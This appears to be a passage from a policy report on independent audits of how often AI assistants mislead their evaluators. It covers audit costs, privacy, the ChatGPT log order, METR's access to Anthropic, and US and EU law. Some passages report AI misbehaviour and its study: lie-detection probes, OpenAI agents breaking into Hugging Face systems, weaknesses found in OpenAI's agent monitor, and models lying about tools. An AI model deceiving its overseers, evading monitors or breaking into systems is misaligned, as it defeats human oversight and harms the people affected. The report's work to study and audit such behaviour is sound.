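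Finally, auditors can send their code to the developer's servers and receive only totals or regression coefficients. No outsider reads a conversation, and the code can process millions of them. The auditors must trust that the developer ran the code unaltered on complete data. To check this, they could ask for a cryptographic record of the code and the file list, and insert test records with known answers to see whether the totals change as they should. The larger limitation is that code can't supply an expert's judgement. It can count citations or measure length, but to assess correctness it needs an automated grader or grades that experts have already given.

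The last two approaches work well together. Experts could grade 3,000 conversations or comparisons in a secure room, and the auditors' code could use those grades to correct an automated grader's results on the rest. Auditors whose access excludes customer data, as METR's has, could not use this design on real conversations, but they could still use it on comparisons of answers to prompts written by staff.

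### The court order for 20 million ChatGPT logs

A copyright case has shown that a developer can hand over a very large number of logs. The New York Times and other news organisations suing OpenAI wanted ChatGPT's outputs so that experts could analyse, among other things, how often it generated false material and attributed it to them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. Measuring how often this happens is close to what an audit would do, although it covers only a narrow kind of error.

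The plaintiffs first asked for 120 million logs, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. On 7 November, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample. She refused to reconsider in December (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*), and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026.

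Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but found them adequately protected by the reduced number of logs, the removal of identifying information, and a protective order restricting use of the material. He also noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. The reduction may be smaller than it sounds. Lee puts the sample at 0.5% of OpenAI's logs, which implies a total of 4 billion, but also describes the total as tens of billions.

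For auditors, the decision to require the whole sample is the most important part. Conversations without the plaintiffs' articles were relevant because they showed what ChatGPT does in general, and auditors need them for the same reason when they calculate an error rate. An audit could intrude on far fewer people, since twenty million is over 6,000 times the 3,000 outputs in the expert audit outlined earlier.

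The parties dispute whether the logs were fit for analysis. In July 2026 the plaintiffs asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and hiding for two years that it had tools to search for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that they also accused OpenAI of making the data it handed over unusable for analysis. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied breaking the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search, and that in August it opposed sanctions that could stop it from relying on the sample. As of 2 November, the case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*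 (Rijo, 2026).

The order shows that a court can find privacy safeguards sufficient for 20 million conversations, but it doesn't cover raters' comparisons or reward-model scores, so it sets no precedent for handing those over. The protective order also keeps the logs within the lawsuit, so other researchers can't use them. The dispute over the data's quality gives auditors a reason to agree on the format, deletion rules and de-identification method before any transfer.

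### Whether Article 40 reaches AI assistants

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to get data from companies without a lawsuit. A national regulator can approve researchers who are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, can protect the data and will publish their results free of charge. The regulator can then require a company to give them access to unpublished data. The company may ask the regulator to change the request if access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative.

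The article applies only to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A stand-alone assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is covered only if the Commission designates it, or part of it, as one of these services. An assistant that searches the web might qualify as a search engine, because the law's definition allows results in any format, but a designation limited to search could leave out its use for coding and personal advice. AI summaries inside an already designated search engine are easier to bring under the article because they are part of that service.

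Even for a designated assistant, the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to public health, elections or fundamental rights. A study of how often people accept wrong medical answers would fit well, but a study of whether programmers approve faulty code would be harder to justify. If researchers requested the preference data behind either product, the provider would probably object that it contains trade secrets.

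## What audits would cost and why developers might resist

A developer could refuse an audit because it costs too much, or because opening its records would expose its users, secrets or mistakes. The objection about cost is the easiest to check, since the required sample sizes are simple to calculate and AI companies already hire experts to grade answers.

### The price of expert grades

Suppose three experts each spend 30 minutes on each of 3,000 outputs, at $100 an hour:

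3,000 × 3 × 0.5 × $100 = $450,000

That sample is large enough to measure a misled rate of 2% to within half a percentage point. Comparing two models would cost about $3.4 million with 11,400 outputs from each, which is enough to detect a fall from 2.1% to 1.6%.

The assumed pay is realistic. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide from a recruiter of experts for AI developers, gives an average range of $75 to $200 an hour for expert-level work in fields such as medicine, law and software. Mercor has reason to quote attractive figures, but Sacra, an investor-research site, also puts its average expert pay above $85 an hour. An auditor hiring through Mercor would pay more than the wage, because contractors receive 60–70% of the company's gross revenue. At that ratio, an expert who earns $100 an hour would cost the auditor $143 to $167 an hour.

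The assumed half hour is less certain. In GDPval, a study of professional tasks by Patwardhan and colleagues, experts ranked two or more pieces of work, often with reference files to read. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, reports that each comparison took them 109 minutes, or 27% of the 404 minutes they needed to do the task. A short chat answer gives a reviewer less to read, so it should take much less time.

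The table applies different times and rates to the same 3,000 outputs, with three experts reviewing each. Only the 109-minute figure was measured. The coding row assumes that reviewing two days' work takes 27% of two days, as in GDPval.

| Outputs | Minutes per grade | Hourly pay | Experts' pay | Price through a recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answers | 15 | $85 | $0.19 million | $0.27–0.32 million |
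| Starting assumption | 30 | $100 | $0.45 million | $0.64–0.75 million |
| Medical answers | 30 | $200 | $0.90 million | $1.3–1.5 million |
| Professional documents | 109 | $100 | $1.6 million | $2.3–2.7 million |
| Legal documents | 109 | $200 | $3.3 million | $4.7–5.5 million |
| Two-day coding tasks | 259 | $150 | $5.8 million | $8.3–9.7 million |

Task length affects the price more than the graders' profession does. Hiring doctors at the top of Mercor's pay range doubles the starting figure, while grading two-day coding tasks multiplies it by 13.

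An auditor can cut the cost from the starting figure of $450,000 to about $155,000 by having one expert grade every output and a second check only the reported cases, instead of having three experts grade everything. A comparison can also focus on the false approval rate. Detecting the rise from 40% to 60% in the worked example takes about 2,150 outputs, or roughly $320,000 with three experts grading each one.

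### The rest of the bill

The other costs depend heavily on the developer's systems, so the amounts below are rough assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | One rate, 3,000 outputs | Two models, 22,800 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert grades | Three per output, 30 minutes at $100 an hour | $450,000 | $3,420,000 |
| Evaluators' verdicts | 10 minutes at $30 an hour | $15,000 | $114,000 |
| Privacy review | 10 minutes at $50 an hour | $25,000 | $190,000 |
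| Adjudication | One hour at $200 for one output in ten | $60,000 | $456,000 |
| Secure access | Two engineers for three months, $25,000 a month each | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Auditor's staff | Three people for four months, $15,000 a month each | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| Total | | $880,000 | $4,510,000 |

A recruiter's margin on the expert grades would raise the total to about $1.1–1.2 million for the smaller audit and $6.0–6.8 million for the larger one. An audit's result also goes out of date when the developer releases a new model. Running the smaller audit four times a year would cost about $3.1 million before the recruiter's margin, if the auditor could reuse the secure system.

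A large developer can afford this. According to Sacra, Mercor has paid its contractors more than $2 million a day, so the $450,000 for expert grades equals less than six hours of those payments. Hornstein and Weinberg describe AI firms' demand for lawyers, doctors and PhD holders to grade models' answers in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. OpenAI has already run a comparable exercise, GDPval, whose main results used nine comparisons for each of seven models on each of 220 tasks, or 13,860 in all. At 109 minutes each, they would have taken about 25,000 hours, though fewer if experts ranked several models' work at once. Patwardhan and colleagues call the evaluation expensive and offer an automated grader for that reason, but they don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

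The cost of an audit matters more to small developers and university researchers. IBM, for example, puts the total cost of its small Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, so an $880,000 audit would add about 9%.

An auditor paid by the developer may be too lenient for fear of losing a client. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular outside audits of leading AI companies. It recommends that auditors disclose financial ties and that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits, such as a common fund that collects money from every developer and chooses the auditors.

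### Trading access for data or computing power

An auditor needs access to the model as well as money, and the developer decides how much access to give. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether an auditor who lacks one resource can make up for it with another. They varied access to the model's internals, data (the number of queries or transcripts available) and compute (the size of the probe, a small neural network that carries out the audit). They did not include expert labour, so their results can't be converted into dollars.

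The researchers trained probes with many combinations of the three resources and measured how well each performed. Combinations that perform equally well form a level curve. If a curve includes one combination with more access and fewer queries and another with less access and more queries, the auditor can make up for less access by using more queries, without losing quality.

They found different exchange rates in three tasks:

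- To estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, the auditor mainly needed more queries and a larger probe. With larger probes, extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, whereas extra access usually reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03.
- To catch a developer that secretly substitutes the model's response to a different input, the auditor needed access. Probes that saw only the final prediction scored about 0.50, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, regardless of how much data or compute they had.
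- To detect lies by four language models, the auditor gained most from seeing one hidden layer, a set of the model's internal activations. The layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less.

In the lie-detection task, more training data made up for most of the missing access. Probes trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to the model's hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of probes trained on 100 transcripts with access to one layer. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98. But these probes had learned from models instructed to lie. On other kinds of lies, average performance with the most data and access fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and extra training data often made it slightly worse. Even extensive access may therefore help little with a kind of deception the auditor has no examples of.

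The misled rate, like the gap between groups, is an average over outputs, so an auditor probably needs additional graded outputs more than access to the model's internals. A developer that refuses to share activations could instead offer a larger random sample of outputs. That sample would not replace activations for testing the claim that a model knew its answer was false.

Goyal and colleagues did not test access to conversation logs, though they say their method could include it. OpenAI's test with WildChat showed that public conversations are a poor replacement for the logs. The substitution task suggests that experts re-grading answers from the text alone might not notice if developers had swapped the answers before handing them over, which is another reason to publish a hash of the outputs first.

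### Privacy and trade secrets

Developers have stated some objections to audits, and researchers have inferred others from companies' incentives. OpenAI, for example, raised privacy objections in the court dispute over 20 million ChatGPT logs.

Privacy is a serious objection to letting outsiders read conversations, but a weak one to publishing totals. A report that 120 of 3,000 answers misled their evaluators identifies nobody, as long as the auditor doesn't give separate figures for very small groups. But experts have to read the 3,000 conversations to produce that total. Asking for consent and using a secure room reduce the intrusion but don't eliminate it. Contracts with business customers may prohibit the reading even with these safeguards, in which case the auditor would have to exclude those conversations and publish their share of traffic.

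The evidence that companies resist access to protect confidential business information is more indirect. Goyal and colleagues report this but quote no developer saying so. The risk is real, because the studies they cite used ordinary API access to infer a model's characteristics, extract training data and copy its abilities into another model. Preference data would reveal more, including which tasks a developer pays people to judge and which answers it rewards. A rival with the grading rules could copy work that took years to refine.

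Measuring the misled rate does not require those secrets, because experts can apply the auditor's public rules to finished answers. A few thousand answers in a secure room would give a rival little to copy. Explaining the rate is harder, since the auditor would need the preference data and the rules that raters followed. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team read such material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a summary or redacted report, and the company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators would get the full version. Companies already share secrets on similar terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to attack their systems. Some of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain from more audits, but these precedents do not depend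 on the contributors' judgement.

Someone has to remove the secrets from the public version, and an independent reviewer would be a better choice than the developer, as with conversation logs. The reviewer could work from a written list of permitted removals. Developers and outside assessors were still arguing over publication rights in October 2026.

### Lawsuits and unfair comparisons

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, suggest that companies stay silent about risks because disclosing them could increase liability and invite lawsuits. This is the researchers' own explanation; no company told them so. A person harmed by a wrong medical answer, for example, could cite a published misled rate as proof that the developer knew of the danger.

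None of the privacy designs would meet this objection, because plaintiffs could use the aggregate rate itself as evidence. A law could bar them from using audit results, but that would deprive people with genuine injuries of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith auditors and warn against leaving a gap in liability. This protection would make auditors safer without removing the developer's legal risk.

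Failing to disclose problems also carries legal risk. Goyal and colleagues cite a lawsuit in which Florida accuses OpenAI of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT. Plaintiffs may also obtain logs and calculate their own rate, as news organisations are trying to do. A developer that had measured, published and reduced a problem might be in a better position than one that had never looked for it, though it would still have to explain why it released the product. The legal objection is the hardest for an audit design to address.

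Developers may also fear that publishing will make them look worse than competitors that publish nothing. No developer's statement directly supports this motive. The closest is OpenAI's warning against comparing scores from different system cards, but that warning is about changes in its own tests.

The fear would be justified if every company chose its own definition of an error, because a ranking can depend on it, as Gemini's did in the EBU's study. Differences in traffic can also reverse a ranking, as in this invented example:

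| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Misled rate, coding | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Misled rate, personal advice | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Coding's share of traffic | 80% | 95% |
| Overall misled rate | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| Overall rate at A's mix of traffic | 3.2% | 3.8% |

Developer B misleads people more often in both kinds of conversation but has the lower overall rate. An auditor shared by all the companies could fix this by using the same definition of an error and the same mix of tasks for each, and publishing each company's actual rate beside the adjusted one.

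The auditor could protect the company that finishes first by holding all the results until an agreed date, then publishing them at the same time, along with a list of companies that declined to take part. It shouldn't wait for every company to agree, because a single reluctant one could then block publication. Companies could still fairly object to comparisons between models of different ages, so the report should give each model's release date.

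### What companies disclose now

Publicly naming companies does not guarantee that they disclose more. The Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators, giving one point for each kind of information they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. It fell partly because the test became harder, with 55 new indicators and only nine left unchanged. The 2025 edition also added several companies, including xAI, which scored 14. But some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before, and OpenAI's score fell by 14 points.

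Disclosure about data labour is poor, although the evidence is indirect. Companies scored an average of 31% on how they acquire training data. Three of the 12 indicators in this category cover the sources of data that people create for training, the instructions workers receive, and their pay, location and protections. OpenAI scored 8%, meeting one of the 12 indicators and therefore at most one of those three. IBM met all 12, which suggests a company can disclose this information and stay in business, though IBM may have had less to lose than a developer of the most capable models.

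Roughly half the companies disclosed the stages of model development and what each stage optimised for, fewer than in earlier editions. Seven of the 13 listed the abilities they targeted in post-training, the stage that includes RLHF. Eight listed the safety measures they added at that stage, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well their measures worked. None of the 100 indicators covers how often raters approve wrong answers, so a company could earn a perfect score without disclosing it.

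These scores describe companies' main models as of May 2025. The Brazilian magazine Exame's report *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still presented them as the current results in October 2026.

Companies gave more mundane reasons than trade secrets or lawsuits for staying out of the index. One said it wasn't an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency didn't suit companies that sell to businesses, and a third that its team was too busy. The third reason may be sincere even at a rich company, since engineers who prepare data for auditors can't work on the next model. Wan and colleagues also note that Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for withholding some information, yet both disclosed enough about how they prevent model theft to earn the index's point for that.

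### Reasons to cooperate

A developer could use an audit to improve its training data. If experts found that raters often approved invented citations, for example, the developer could change the instructions, give raters search tools or send those answers to specialists. If a developer spends $100 million a year on human judgements and 5% of them are wrong, it pays $5 million a year for labels that train the model in the wrong direction, which is several times the cost of the smaller audit. OpenAI's work on CriticGPT shows that at least one developer considers rater error worth expensive research, though that doesn't mean the company wants outsiders to measure it.

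Business customers may also demand assurance. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues infer that business buyers need more information because they take on risks when they build a model into their own products. This explanation fits how IBM advertises its models, with trust and governance as reasons to choose them. However, Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored only 39, and one company considered transparency unsuitable for business-focused firms.

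Insurers and governments could add to the pressure. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments make audits a condition of buying advanced AI systems, particularly for health and defence, and require their suppliers to insure explicitly against AI risks. An insurer could use a misled rate to price cover for wrong medical advice.

Developers might also want credit for improvement, which they can claim only if they publish the earlier, worse rate. OpenAI published the rates at which its deception monitor flagged o3 and gpt-5-thinking, so it could show that the rate had fallen with gpt-5-thinking. It has also voluntarily released less flattering results, such as the rise in lying about tools with GPT-5.4 and its coding-agent monitor's tendency to underrate unfamiliar kinds of serious misbehaviour. OpenAI's reasons for publishing these results are not documented, and a wish for credit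 is only one possibility.

The Transparency Index gives little reward for disclosures like these. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI discloses significantly more than Anthropic about how its released models affect users' mental health, but no indicator gives points for it. An index that awarded points for publishing a misled rate, whether high or low, would give developers a reason to reveal bad results. It should award them only if an outside auditor has checked the sample, because a developer that chooses its own measures can stop publishing a measure when its results get worse.

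## Which laws and agreements give auditors access

An outside auditor can check a developer's sample only if a contract or a law gives them access to the records. To measure a misled rate and explain it, the auditor needs to read production outputs, see the rater judgements used to train the model and publish the result. None of the arrangements for AI models in the table clearly allows all three. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest, but its relevant parts concern content moderation on very large platforms.

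| Arrangement | Can the auditor see production outputs? | Can the auditor see rater judgements? | Can the auditor publish a rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | No, customer data is off limits | Possibly, since they are not a listed exclusion | Yes, subject to narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's contracts with assessors | No general right | No general right | Yes, but OpenAI can redact confidential information |
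| White House accord (voluntary) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No | No | No, developers publish their own reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Unlikely, since it appears to target severe risks | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| California bills SB 813 and AB 1405 | No general right | No general right | No general right |
| Proposed federal FRONTIER Act | No right while it is a proposal | No right while it is a proposal | No right while it is a proposal |
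| EU AI Act and code of practice | Possibly, for experts appointed by the regulator | Possibly, on the same terms | No independent right |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, moderation records at very large platforms | Yes, moderators' decisions where relevant | Yes, the platform must publish error rates and the audit report |

### METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The six team members have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants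 s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the team works apart from the rest of METR's staff.

Anthropic cannot veto what the METR team publishes. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), it can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. METR has promised that its report will describe the limits of its access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

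These terms should let METR publish a misled rate even if it is embarrassing, but the ban on customer data prevents METR from calculating one. If the ban covers consumer chats as well as business traffic, as the wording suggests, METR can't draw a random sample of real answers, have experts re-grade them or compare the grades with users' ratings.

As a substitute, METR could re-grade Claude's answers to Anthropic's employees, if those don't count as customer data. But employees of an AI company probably ask about software far more often than about divorce or illness, and Anthropic's study of disempowerment found the highest risks in personal conversations. METR could also have Claude answer prompts from a public dataset, which would give only a rough estimate.

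Anthropic could instead draw the sample and hire the graders while METR checks the code, the instructions and the totals. METR could catch a badly designed measurement, but it would have to trust that the hidden conversations were complete and unaltered. An exception letting METR read a few thousand conversations in a secure room, with users' consent, would solve more of the problem.

Rater judgements may be easier to obtain, because many come from paid raters and the list of exclusions doesn't include them. METR could have experts re-grade comparisons on staff-written prompts, as suggested earlier. Anthropic describes training information as commercially sensitive, so it might redact the prompts or the raters' instructions, but METR could still report how often raters preferred the wrong answer.

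Lack of money need not prevent audits. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, roughly 80 times the estimated $880,000 cost of a small audit.

### The three tiers

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
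| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions that the evaluator may publicly challenge | None |
| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier | METR |

Anthropic could refuse to let an auditor in the lowest tier publish a misled rate it had measured. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio broader rights afterwards.

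Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work but thinks pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture also has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that neither company's press release mentions this possible conflict.

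### What redactions removed from METR's November report

METR has already published one detailed assessment based on Anthropic's internal records, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and let METR interview employees. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this work was separate from the embedded evaluation, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

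The redaction terms were broader than those announced for the embedded team, since Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

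An audit of misleading answers could run into the same difficulty. A misled rate of 3% would be of little use to a competitor, so it would probably not be redacted. The contract should also protect the grading rules and the minimum disclosure described earlier from redaction, because readers need them to judge the rate.

Despite the access, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated how much development was accelerating. In an earlier review of the February report, METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, partly because of the sample size and wording of a survey about model use.

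### The dispute over publication rights

A week before the METR announcement, evaluators' right to publish was less secure. A Reuters report carried by The Indian Express said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks said both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October. One said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October.

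Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and choice of what to publish. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them, which matches the terms of its lowest tier. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It normally redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

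Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator can't publish confidential information without the company's consent. If "confidential" is defined to include an unpublished figure for how often a model misled its evaluators, a developer could block its publication without claiming any control over the auditor's conclusions.

The companies also feared that embedded staff might take secrets to a rival. The measures discussed included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from being embedded at one company while working at another. The second measure would make it harder for one team to compare developers using the same definitions and mix of tasks, as described in the previous section. The evaluating organisation could use separate teams, but it would then need to check that they graded the same way.

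An incident in July shows how OpenAI's terms can work in practice. After OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research investigated. Goyal and colleagues note that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. The investigation was meant to take two days. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after they had noticed gaps.

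METR and Redwood edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, which also redacted non-public information. The investigators stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received, but acknowledged that fear of discouraging developers from inviting investigators had influenced some of their decisions. An auditor who re-grades random outputs would face the same pressure and might have more trouble spotting missing records, because ordinary conversations don't form a sequence with obvious gaps.

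In October, METR published the results of another project at OpenAI. An employee from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new weaknesses. This kind of test can reveal misbehaviour that a monitor misses, but it doesn't measure how often users believe wrong answers.

Evaluators often get little time before a model's release. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release, and SecureBio says it received four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, at least 20 business days are often necessary. Even 20 would be a short time to recruit experts and grade 3,000 outputs, so an audit of misleading answers would have to continue after release, when real traffic exists.

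More than 200 researchers have signed a letter that calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Some former OpenAI staff have linked their dismissal to their contact with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with employees. These interviews could help an auditor discover an omitted log or a changed grading rule, but only if employees believe they can speak safely.

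### The model in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues propose a more regular system, in which private auditors verify developers' claims and assess their practices against agreed standards. The auditors would choose what to measure instead of checking only the measures the company prefers. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

The proposal covers deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction. Unintended behaviour includes harm from unreliable performance, and the proposal's examples of system failures include false medical information and buggy code. An audit of misleading outputs would therefore fit the proposal, though it does not specifically call for a misled rate.

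The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they can support, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The last column below illustrates how the levels could apply to a misled rate and is not part of the proposal.

| Level | What the level involves | What it might mean for a misled rate |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with more reliance on information from the company | The developer supplies a sample and its records, and the auditor re-grades the outputs |
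| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company | The auditor draws the sample from the logs and interviews staff about exclusions |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, with methods that are not yet feasible | The auditor also compares the logs with independent records |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company, also not yet feasible | The auditor can show that nobody removed or altered relevant outputs |

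Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They ask for access, in proportion to the audit's scope and level, to model internals, training processes, governance documents, staff and records of how companies allocate computing power. Preference data could fall under training processes. User conversations would need to be covered more explicitly, because access to a model's internals does not include its past answers.

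They also recommend that audit conclusions expire when the conditions behind them change. A misled rate, for example, could go out of date within weeks if the developer changed the system prompt. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger new reviews, and automated checks would look for smaller changes. A public-interest body modelled on the US regulator of financial auditors would set standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. People who moved between AI companies and auditing firms would have to observe a cooling-off period.

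### American laws and the White House accord

The accord that President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed in September 2026 is much less specific. The companies promised to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The one-page document doesn't explain how the reviews should work, so a company could meet the promise with a study of misleading answers or with a review of its cybersecurity. No regulator could enforce the promise.

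California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents. Goyal and colleagues point out that the law defines these incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face breach did not trigger the reporting duty, nor would wrong tax advice that a thousand users accepted.

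New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a safety plan and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The state could learn about a disaster that a misleading answer contributed to, but developers don't have to sample ordinary conversations to measure how often people approve the model's errors.

Illinois goes further and requires outside evaluation under SB 315. NPR overlooked this law when it reported, soon after the accord was signed, that no law imposed such a duty. SB 315 appears to cover the same kinds of severe risk as the other state laws, so an evaluator checking a company's precautions against catastrophe would have little reason to read a random sample of ordinary requests, such as cooking questions and spreadsheet formulas, or the preference data behind them.

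Two California bills deal more with auditors than with the content of audits. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would give developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to supply a misled rate if certifiers required one, but the bill didn't oblige certifiers to do so. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register could help developers find qualified auditors, but it would not give auditors access to developers' logs.

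Goyal and colleagues note that some federal bills would require audits of frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal, so auditors can't rely on it for access. For any of these measures to be useful for ordinary errors, lawmakers would have to specify which outputs auditors sample and which rate is published, because a general duty to hire an auditor lets the developer and auditor settle both in their contract.

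### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

European regulators have stronger powers to investigate. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and can appoint independent experts to help. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Article 91 lets the Commission demand further information it needs to assess compliance. These powers might cover conversation logs or preference data in a particular investigation, but the experts would work for the regulator and could not decide on their own to publish how often a model misleads its evaluators.

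The law's definition of systemic risk includes large-scale harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights, which could conceivably cover widespread acceptance of wrong medical advice. The accompanying voluntary code of practice concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest of these to misleading an evaluator, but it covers strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour, so a coding assistant that mistakenly reports a faulty repair as working wouldn't normally count.

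The code also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not define the term, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out. They propose a common way to describe access for tests of dangerous capabilities, covering the model, information about its training and safety, and the time available. An audit of misleading outputs would need another category for records of real use.

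Other parts of the AI Act come closer to covering ordinary errors. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But the Act doesn't require providers to measure how often people approve a system's errors, and most everyday uses of a chatbot fall outside the high-risk category.

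### Error rates in content moderation

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms, apart from the smallest companies, to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of a different kind of automated judgement, content moderation. Very large platforms must break these figures down by official EU language. Platforms must also report how many moderation decisions they reversed after complaints, which resembles the overturn rate described earlier.

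The reported error rate depends heavily on how an error is defined. Suppose a platform's software removes a million posts, 50,000 of them wrongly, and users successfully appeal 10,000 removals. The platform would report an error rate of 1% if it counted only successful appeals, while experts re-grading a random sample would find 5%. Neither figure would include harmful posts that the software wrongly left up. Complaints would also undercount misleading answers, as with OpenAI's search for conversations in which the user's mood got worse.

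Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The company must give the auditors access to relevant data and premises and answer their questions, and the auditors' fees may not depend on the result. The company must then publish the audit report, although it can remove confidential information. The current law guarantees these audits for an AI assistant only if the Commission designates the service, but lawmakers could apply the same structure to other AI assistants.

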